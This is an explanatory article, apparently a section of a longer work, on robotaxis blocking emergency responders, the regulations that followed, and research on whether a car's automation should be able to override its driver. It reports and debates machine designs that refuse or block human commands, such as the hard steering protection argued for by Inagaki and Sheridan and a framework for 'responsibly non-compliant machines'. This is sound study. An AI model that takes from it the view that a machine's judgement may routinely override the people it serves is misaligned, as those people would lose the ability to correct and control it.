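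California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again after the first impact. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later. NHTSA was also investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in the road. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

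### Waymo taxis that stayed where they were

When a power cut in late December 2025 switched off traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo taxis stopped and piled up at junctions. The city held a public hearing about the incident on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police had to help clear Waymo taxis from at least four junctions, according to Futurism, which drew on reporting by SFGate. Officers called the company or a tow truck, or moved the cars themselves. One of Carroll's staff phoned Waymo and spent nearly an hour on hold.

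California law requires drivers to treat a junction with dead signals as an all-way stop. Human drivers then take turns, partly by using gestures and eye contact. A driverless car can follow the same rule, but it has to work out whose turn it is among drivers who may not be following the rule. If the software's confidence is low, it can send a request to remote assistance.

This works well when questions arrive a few at a time. Suppose 20 assistants serve 200 cars and each question takes 40 seconds to answer. The assistants can answer 30 questions a minute. If each car sends a question every 20 minutes, only 10 arrive each minute, and most cars get an answer almost immediately. If a power cut makes all 200 cars send a question at once, the last one waits nearly seven minutes, and it may have to send another at the next junction where the traffic lights are out.

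The same common cause locked out a whole fleet of trains in 2019, and there were too few technicians to reach them all. Remote assistants don't have to travel, but there can still be too few of them. A power cut can also disrupt the mobile network that connects them to the cars.

Requiring remote approval after every collision would put much less strain on the system than requiring it whenever a car is unsure. Collisions are rare and mostly unconnected, so two cars would seldom need approval at the same time. Dark traffic signals affect every car in the area at once, so the software has to be able to handle most of those junctions without help.

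On 1 March, the day before the hearing, a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The taxi had frozen across the street, and the ambulance driver had to reverse out and take another route. Futurism does not report how long the delay lasted or whether it affected any patient.

A single taxi with room to move should have been a much easier problem than a citywide power cut. The ambulance crew could see what needed to happen, but the taxi had no driver to wave at or shout to. Software can recognise sirens and flashing lights, but it also has to work out which way the ambulance needs to go and whether moving the taxi would make the blockage worse.

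### Who can make the car do what

Several people and systems can influence a stopped taxi, and each has a different kind of control.

| Who acts | What they can make the car do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Drive on, pull over or stay | It depends on what the sensors detect |
| Remote assistance | Follow advice, such as that the way is clear | The software still has to do the driving |
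| Company field staff | Move under manual control, or leave on a tow truck | They have to get there first |
| Police and firefighters | Move under manual control, or leave on a tow truck | They have other work in an emergency |
| Local emergency officials | Leave or avoid an area, on the company's instruction | The car has to be able to drive |

Remote assistants cannot turn the wheel, so they can help a car that is unsure of its way but not one that has lost the ability to steer. In *remote driving*, by contrast, a person operates the vehicle from a distance. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* recognises both roles and sets qualification and training requirements for each. A remote driver could move a car whose planning software had failed, but would need a fast, reliable video link. With even a half-second delay, a car at 10 mph travels more than two metres before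 the driver sees what has happened.

Field staff can solve more problems, because they can look under the car and then drive it. Cruise's first team reached the October 2023 crash in 10 to 15 minutes, which is quick for a breakdown service but too long for an ambulance crew to wait. In a citywide power cut, staff would also have to get through traffic jams that the stopped cars had helped create.

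Emergency officials have the broadest but least direct power, which is to tell a company to keep its whole fleet out of an area around a fire or a shooting. This works best on taxis that have not yet entered the area. A taxi that has already stopped inside it may receive the instruction but be unable to leave.

### How responders take manual control

A responder's authority to drive a stopped taxi comes largely from arrangements made in advance. In California, the company must give emergency services a plan for dealing with its vehicles. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the plan must explain how to remove a vehicle from the road, and the company must support training for responders. Responders at the scene can also speak to the company's staff through a communication link.

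Someone must disengage the automated driving system before driving the car by hand. An early 2026 draft of California's testing rules, the DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), calls this "conventional mode". In this mode, a person in the driver's seat physically controls the vehicle, which behaves much like an ordinary car.

Conventional mode is also useful when a car has to stay put. If rescuers are working under a taxi, disengaging the automation removes the risk that the software will move the car to pull over. The crews who freed the woman in San Francisco relied on remote assistants to keep the car still, but rescuers would probably prefer a car that cannot start by itself. Rescuers still need to take precautions with the electric motor and battery, as in any crashed electric car.

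Companies have to balance access against security. If anyone could switch a taxi to manual driving, a thief could take it, or a passer-by could move it with a passenger inside. But an identity check that is too strict delays firefighters in an emergency. The company can confirm a person's identity by phone, but only if someone answers the call.

Manual control is of little use in a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs such taxis in San Francisco. The taxis' software or Zoox staff may still be able to move them, but if not, responders need a way to push or tow them.

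### The dispute over roadside assistance

At the March hearing, Carroll complained that police and firefighters were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" and considered this untenable. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, asked Waymo what it was doing so that responders could help people in a crisis. Sam Cooper, an incident response specialist at Waymo, replied that the company had helped train 1,000 first responders in San Francisco online. Mahmood took this to mean that Waymo still expected responders to do the work and would only train them to do it better.

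Waymo told SFGate that responders had asked to be able to move its cars. According to Futurism, the company recognised the need but did "not seek to make it the default". It aims to use the feature as little as possible and prefers its cars to leave the traffic lane by themselves when appropriate.

Both accounts can be true. A fire chief may well want crews to be able to move a taxi that blocks a hydrant and still object if they have to do it every week. The disagreement is mainly about how often responders have to step in and who pays for their time. Comparing the number of manual interventions with the number of trips would show whether interventions remain rare. Carroll's figure of four junctions is a minimum for a single event, so it does not show how common the problem is on an ordinary day.

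Waymo's position is strongest when a responder is already standing next to the car. Moving it by hand may take only a minute or two, which is faster than any field team could manage. The city has the better case when officers must leave other work to deal with a car that is only obstructing traffic. For example, during a power cut, police may be needed to direct traffic at the junctions where the taxis have stopped.

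The city also has reason to worry about Waymo's incentives, because the more reliably police and other responders move its stopped cars, the less the company gains by hiring staff to collect them. Charging Waymo for each intervention would weaken its incentive to rely on responders and still leave them free to act in an emergency, but it would not make up for the time they could have spent helping someone else.

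Waymo's preference for having cars clear the lane by themselves is sensible in most stops, but Cruise's software was also attempting to clear the lane in October 2023. A rule for both cases has to distinguish stops in which the car may have hit someone. For instance, it could let a car move by itself after a navigation problem but require a person to check after any collision with a possible pedestrian.

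### California's response times

California's *AB1777*, which became law in 2024, lets emergency officials send a driverless taxi company an *emergency geofencing message*, which marks out an area on the map. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The bill also calls for a way for responders near a vehicle to speak to a remote human operator.

The California DMV adopted regulations in 2026 that require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, as it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

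The 30-second limit addresses Carroll's complaint about the phone call. It would cut a wait of nearly an hour to 30 seconds or less, if companies keep enough staff for the worst day. Calls peak during power cuts, so a company that staffs its phone line for an average evening is likely to miss the limit then.

The two-minute limit covers only the time a company has to send the instruction, and a car may need longer to drive out of the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that some commenters objected that an earlier draft went beyond the 2024 law, and the department changed the definition to match the statute. A company must now direct its fleet to "leave or avoid" the area for as long as the emergency official specifies.

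That wording is fair to a company whose car is stuck behind a fire engine. But neither limit sets a time by which a stopped car must move. A company could answer the phone in 10 seconds, send its instruction in one minute and still have a taxi blocking the road half an hour later.

Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that a company that breaks the geofencing rules may have its permit restricted or suspended. The regulations also require companies to update their plans for responders every year and provide access to manual override systems.

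Since July, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", according to Covington. The DMV presents the notice as a way to cite companies for their vehicles' moving violations. It fills a gap, because a driverless taxi has no driver to ticket. It seems better suited to a car that runs a red light than to one that will not move.

### Texas and the federal government

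Texas also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that the new regulations would require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets. The state could then suspend a company's licence, as California suspended Cruise's permits. A response plan helps a crew that has time to follow it, but the ambulance driver in Austin needed the taxi to move within seconds.

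In a July 2026 call to action, NHTSA warned the whole industry that an automated vehicle that cannot interact safely with first responders is a danger to the public (Leong, 2026, *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*). The agency called companies to meetings by the end of that month to present solutions they could use immediately.

Leaders of emergency services had told federal regulators that driverless fleets, and Waymo's in particular, appeared to be "backsliding". They described cars that froze on active roads, broke traffic laws and failed to recognise basic safety markers. These reports come from people who have to deal with the failures, but Leong gives no rates. A fleet that doubles its mileage could freeze twice as often without any change in its software, and crews would still have twice as many stopped cars to deal with.

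A call to action does not create a new legal duty, but NHTSA can already order a recall when it finds a safety defect. Cruise's recall shows that a defect can lie entirely in what the software does after the car has stopped. Cruise's cars moved when they should have stayed still, but NHTSA could argue that software is also defective if it leaves a working car blocking an ambulance. That would be harder to prove because the agency would have to show that the car could have moved safely.

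## Whether the driver or the machine should have the last word

A robotaxi company can decide in advance to let firefighters overrule its software. Carmakers similarly have to decide whether a car should always defer to the driver or sometimes block a driver who is about to make a dangerous mistake. Paragraph 6.3.6 of UN Regulation 157 permits blocking in narrow circumstances, but it doesn't establish which design leads to fewer crashes.

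Makoto Itoh and Toshiyuki Inagaki, of the University of Tsukuba in Japan, have studied this with colleagues in driving simulators. In their main scenario, the driver starts to change lanes while another car is alongside or coming up fast from behind.

### Stiffening the wheel or cancelling the steering

With *soft protection*, the steering wheel becomes harder to turn towards the danger, but a driver who turns it hard enough can override the resistance and change lanes. With *hard protection*, the car cancels the driver's steering for a while and stays in its lane, however hard the driver turns the wheel.

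*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compared hard and soft protection with a simple warning sound when another car was in the driver's blind spot. Hard protection prevented collisions better than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems.

Earlier experiments had found more resistance. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai) reported that warnings and automatic action both prevented accidents, but that acceptance depended on the context. Participants accepted automatic action as long as it could not surprise them. According to *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012), drivers in these early experiments readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change.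 Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike it when a machine stops them from doing what they want.

The results may differ because of what the driver could see. A driver can't see a car in the blind spot, so nothing contradicts the machine's judgement. But a car approaching from behind is visible in the mirror, and the driver may believe there is enough room.

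### When the system misses a hazard

The early experiments assumed a computer that never misjudged the traffic or the driver. Husam Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* later tested systems with blind spots. Drivers travelled at 80 km/h on a simulated two-lane highway and overtook slower cars. Soft protection raised the friction torque on the steering wheel from 1 to 9.6 newton metres. Turning a wheel 38 cm across against that torque takes about 50 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag. Hard protection disconnected the steering wheel from the road wheels, so the driver could control only speed.

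The first experiment, in 2016, had 48 drivers, and half used each system. Both systems could detect a car in the blind spot, but neither could detect a car approaching fast from behind or a car ahead that braked suddenly just after the driver or the system had abandoned a lane change. For the second experiment, in 2017 and 2018, the researchers extended detection to the whole dangerous area of the next lane. They divided 40 drivers into four groups of ten, and each driver faced four hazards.

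| Support | Collisions, some hazards undetectable | Collisions, wider detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 27 of 40 |
| Soft protection | 39 of 96 | 10 of 40 |
| Hard protection | 43 of 96 | 0 of 40 |
| Adaptive system | Not tested | 5 of 40 |

The adaptive system used hard protection only when another car was in the blind spot. When the other car was elsewhere, the system stiffened the steering wheel by an amount that depended on that car's position.

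With good detection, hard protection was clearly the safest. When the system could miss hazards, hard protection had no advantage, and the difference between 39 and 43 collisions could be due to chance. The two experiments used different drivers and partly different hazards, so they can only be compared roughly. The result of zero collisions is also uncertain, because a system with a true collision rate of 7% would have about a 1 in 20 chance of having none in 40 trials. The simulator also gave the machine an advantage, because its screens did not show the blind spot, so drivers gained nothing by looking over their shoulder, as a careful driver would on a real road.

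Drivers trusted hard protection less than the alternatives, although it was the safest system. Those in the first experiment trusted soft protection slightly more. Those in the second trusted the adaptive system more, although they crashed only when using it. Drivers also turned the wheel further under hard protection, which Muslim and Itoh take as a sign that they understood it less well. The car could swerve if it returns control while the wheel is still turned.

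Practice appeared to help. In a third experiment, 42 drivers attended four sessions over a month. They had 77 collisions in 168 hazardous drives without support, 26 when they first used the adaptive system, and then 8 and finally none after training. No comparison group repeated the drives without training, so some of the improvement may have come from meeting the same four hazards again.

### A probabilistic argument for machine authority

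Many engineers hold that a human must have final authority over automation. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that this is right only in some situations. They defend *machine-initiated transfer of authority*, in which the machine takes over a decision without the human's consent.

Their argument about lane changes makes four assumptions:

- The computer has to detect that the driver is starting a lane change and then judge whether the next lane is safe. It can make a mistake at either step.
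- Mistakes at the two steps are independent.
- Once the computer decides to warn or block the driver, the equipment works.
- The driver may ignore a warning or push through soft protection, but can't override hard protection.

Let *a* be the chance that the computer detects a real attempt to change lanes, and *u* the chance that it recognises an unsafe lane as unsafe. Let *b* be the chance that the driver gives up the attempt after getting a warning or feeling the wheel stiffen.

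For a warning or soft protection to prevent a collision, the computer has to detect the attempt, recognise the danger and persuade the driver to stop. The chance of all three is

*a* × *u* × *b*.

Hard protection does not need the driver's agreement, so its chance of preventing the collision is

*a* × *u*.

Since *b* can't be more than 1, hard protection always does at least as well. This holds even if the computer makes many mistakes, because the same mistakes reduce the benefit of all three systems. It also holds if the two steps aren't independent. If heavy rain made both fail together, the chance of a correct detection would change by the same amount for each system.

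The computer can also oppose a safe lane change. If *f* is the chance that it judges a safe lane to be unsafe, it opposes a safe lane change with probability *a* × *f*. This is again the same for all three systems, but the consequences differ. A needless warning is annoying, and a driver can push through a needlessly stiff wheel, but hard protection prevents the driver from changing lanes.

In this invented example, *a* is 0.95, *u* is 0.98, *f* is 0.02, and *b* is 0.4 for a warning and 0.6 for soft protection. The 0.6 is close to the 63% reduction in collisions, from 27 to 10, that soft protection produced in Muslim and Itoh's second experiment. Out of 10,000 attempted lane changes, 100 are unsafe.

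| Support | Unsafe lane changes prevented, out of 100 | Safe lane changes opposed, out of 9,900 | Can the driver still go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 37 | 188 | Yes |
| Soft protection | 56 | 188 | Yes, with more force |
| Hard protection | 93 | 188 | No |

Hard protection prevents 37 more unsafe lane changes than soft protection, but it also blocks 188 safe ones. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the harm of each wrongly blocked change as a lost chance to change lanes. This understates the harm if the driver is swerving around something the car has not detected, like the mattress in the motorway example.

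The argument can be extended to include that cost. Let *r* be the share of attempted lane changes that are unsafe, and *h* the chance that blocking a safe one causes a crash as serious as those the system prevents. If drivers with soft protection always push through when the lane is safe, hard protection is better when

*r* × *u* × (1 − *b*) > (1 − *r*) × *f* × *h*.

| Driver | Share of attempts that are unsafe | Hard protection is better if *h* is below |
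|---|---|---|
| Attentive, has checked the mirror | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Average driver in the example | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 5 |
| Has just woken up | 1 in 5 | Any value |

Hard protection is better for the driver who has just woken up, even if every wrongly blocked lane change ends in a crash. For an attentive driver, it is better in routine overtaking but probably worse in an emergency swerve, when *h* may be close to 1. This supports blocking an inattentive driver but only stiffening the wheel for an attentive one, as Regulation 157 would allow.

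Inagaki and Sheridan make the same argument for braking. Automatic braking prevents more crashes than a warning because it does not depend on the driver's response. Its main risk is that the vehicle may brake for a danger that doesn't exist and be hit from behind.

Automatic action has a further advantage over warnings because it benefits more from waiting. A computer that waits longer before judging a situation can collect more evidence and make fewer mistakes, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react.

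*Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a rule for when to intervene. For a given position, speed and direction, the method estimates whether any combination of steering and braking could still avoid an obstacle. The car leaves the driver alone while an escape is easily available and intervenes just before none is left. The researchers built the estimate from more than 300 recorded manoeuvres by four drivers and tested the method on a real vehicle. Such a rule would interfere less with drivers who can cope by themselves, but it still depends on correct detection, because a falsely detected car can also trigger it.

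### The case for an override in every situation

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, take the opposite view. They offer designers fourteen rules of thumb, based on a review of 120 articles and two rounds of feedback from practitioners. Under one of these, "Defer to People", users must always be able to take full control of a system because they are responsible for what it does.

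The best argument for this rule is that a machine often can't detect its own errors. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with mud on its sensors, which may register obstacles on a clear road. The car can't correct an error it hasn't detected, so someone else has to, but hard protection prevents the driver from doing so when it matters.

A driver may also have information that the machine lacks. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), Inagaki (2018) considers hard protection effective if the machine's judgement is guaranteed to be free of error. He then describes a tanker full of petrol braking suddenly just ahead. A driver who can't stop in time might prefer a glancing collision with a car in the next lane to hitting the tanker. A system that checks only whether the next lane is clear would block that choice, even though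 it had correctly judged that the lane was occupied.

The remaining argument concerns blame. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that people who are too busy to supervise automation will still be held responsible for actions they could not control. Inagaki and Sheridan start from a similar concern but conclude that it may be unwise to blame a driver who had full authority and too little time to use it. Both points count against giving a person responsibility without a real chance to act. If a car overrides the driver's steering and a crash follows, it would be hard to justify holding the driver responsible for the override.

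Jalaeian and colleagues' main example of automation that overrode people is the Boeing 737 Max. Its software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up, and two crashes killed 346 people. The pilots had switches that could cut power to the motor moving the tail, but they had to work out what was wrong while several alarms distracted them. The switches, like the Lexus button that drivers had to hold for three seconds, show that people may not be able to use an override in time.

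"Defer to People" makes no exception for users who are unfit to decide. Read literally, it would rule out alcohol interlocks, which drunk drivers can't override. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristics still need testing in practice. The practitioners judged how clear and useful the rules were, which doesn't establish whether an unconditional override prevents more accidents than it causes.

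Airliner manufacturers faced this choice before carmakers did. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) traces soft and hard protection back to aviation. In normal operation, hard protection stops an Airbus with electronic flight controls from banking beyond about 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. The Boeing 777 has soft protection, which makes the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches its limits but lets the pilot push past them. These limits mostly concern the aircraft's own speed, angle and load, which several sensors measure independently. Airbus aircraft drop some of the hard limits when the sensors disagree. A car has to judge what other road users are doing, which is much harder to measure. Pilots are also trained extensively, which helps them predict what the automation will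 do, whereas a driver may first encounter hard protection in an emergency.

### Refusals that the user can challenge

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) take a middle position. They argue that a useful machine must sometimes refuse a command, but must give its reasons, and that the user's right to overrule it should depend on those reasons.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override the refusal? |
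|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The command is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| The machine has something more useful to do | In an emergency |

A user who overrides a refusal would have to show they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. When the objection is legal or ethical, Slavkovik and colleagues want a structured dialogue as well.

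One example from Slavkovik and colleagues is difficult to fit into this scheme. A blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross the road at a green light, but the robot refuses because a driver is running the red light. The danger is to the user, so the user should be able to challenge the refusal. Yet the researchers also place this example among those in which the user should have no choice. The difference may be what the user knows. A surgeon who insists on a risky operation understands the risk, but the blind person doesn't know that the car is coming. On that reading, users may accept a danger to themselves only if they know what it is, so the machine's explanation is essential.

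The proposal suits a refused restart better than a blocked swerve. The driver of a stationary car may have a minute to read that the computer has detected possible damage to the high-voltage wiring, look around and insist on moving, but a driver swerving at motorway speed has no time to read a justification. For steering, the closest practical equivalent is soft protection, in which the wheel stiffens as a warning. The driver can override it by pushing harder, but still doesn't learn the reason for it.

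### When other people bear the risk

Slavkovik and colleagues don't let the user override the machine when the danger is to others, because the people at risk can't consent. A driver who steers into an occupied lane endangers the people in the other car, so their rule would support hard protection in that case. Few driving decisions endanger only the driver. Even on an empty road, there may be a child in the back seat who can't meaningfully accept a risk.

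But the table covers only the danger of obeying the command, and refusing it can also endanger others. A car that won't restart on a level crossing puts train passengers at risk, and they have not consented to that either. If the driver may never override a refusal that protects others, the risk to a rescuer who might touch a damaged cable could outweigh the risk to a trainload of people. A better test would compare the risks to others from obeying and from refusing.

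The driver's consent can then affect the result but not decide it alone. In the earlier comparison, restarting is better when the probability of a dangerous fault is below *W* / *F*, the harm of staying put divided by the harm of restarting with the fault. If a driver who is alone would bear 90% of *F* and knowingly accepts that share, only the remaining tenth counts against restarting, and the limit on the probability of a fault becomes ten times higher. A train driver's consent would raise the limit much less, because passengers bore much of the risk of fire and electrocution that led Siemens to remove the drivers' reset.

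Having the driver accept liability is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. It determines who pays after an accident but doesn't protect the person who gets hurt, and a driver in a hurry will probably agree to almost anything to get the car moving.

### Whether drivers use the control they have

*Meaningful human control* is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that responsibility for its actions should lead back to at least one person. A legal right to override the system doesn't guarantee either condition.

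*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 drivers experienced two ways of sharing the steering. The drivers wore virtual reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way rural road. The car held 50 km/h by itself, and the drivers had no pedals, so they could only steer.

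With *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time. With *traded control*, the automation steered alone until the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, a very light touch, and then gave up the steering. It began to take over again once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second. Each person drove once without automation and then four times in each mode. On every automated drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a crash.

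Drivers reacted sooner with shared control than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, kept a slightly larger margin before a collision, and needed less force at the peak of their steering. Takeovers were more frequent with shared control, but George and colleagues counted them differently in the two modes. A takeover meant switching off the automation's steering in traded control and starting to steer against the automation in shared control. The higher count may therefore partly reflect how the two modes work.

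The number of takeovers had no clear relationship with how responsible drivers felt. Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The researchers suggest that a late reaction may feel more like being in charge because it requires a larger correction. A driver's sense of control is therefore a poor measure of how well that driver could prevent a crash.

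Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pulled the wheel in different directions. One driver said they felt less responsible when shared control forced them into certain moves, and another felt the same when traded control left their hands with nothing to do. Soft protection has this problem too, because a wheel stiff enough to stop a mistake may also make the driver feel less responsible for the result.

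George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. The drivers were 23 to 36 years old and came from one university's community. They also knew that the automation might fail, and it failed on every automated drive. On a real road, a driver might go years without such a failure and would probably react later than the people in the simulator.
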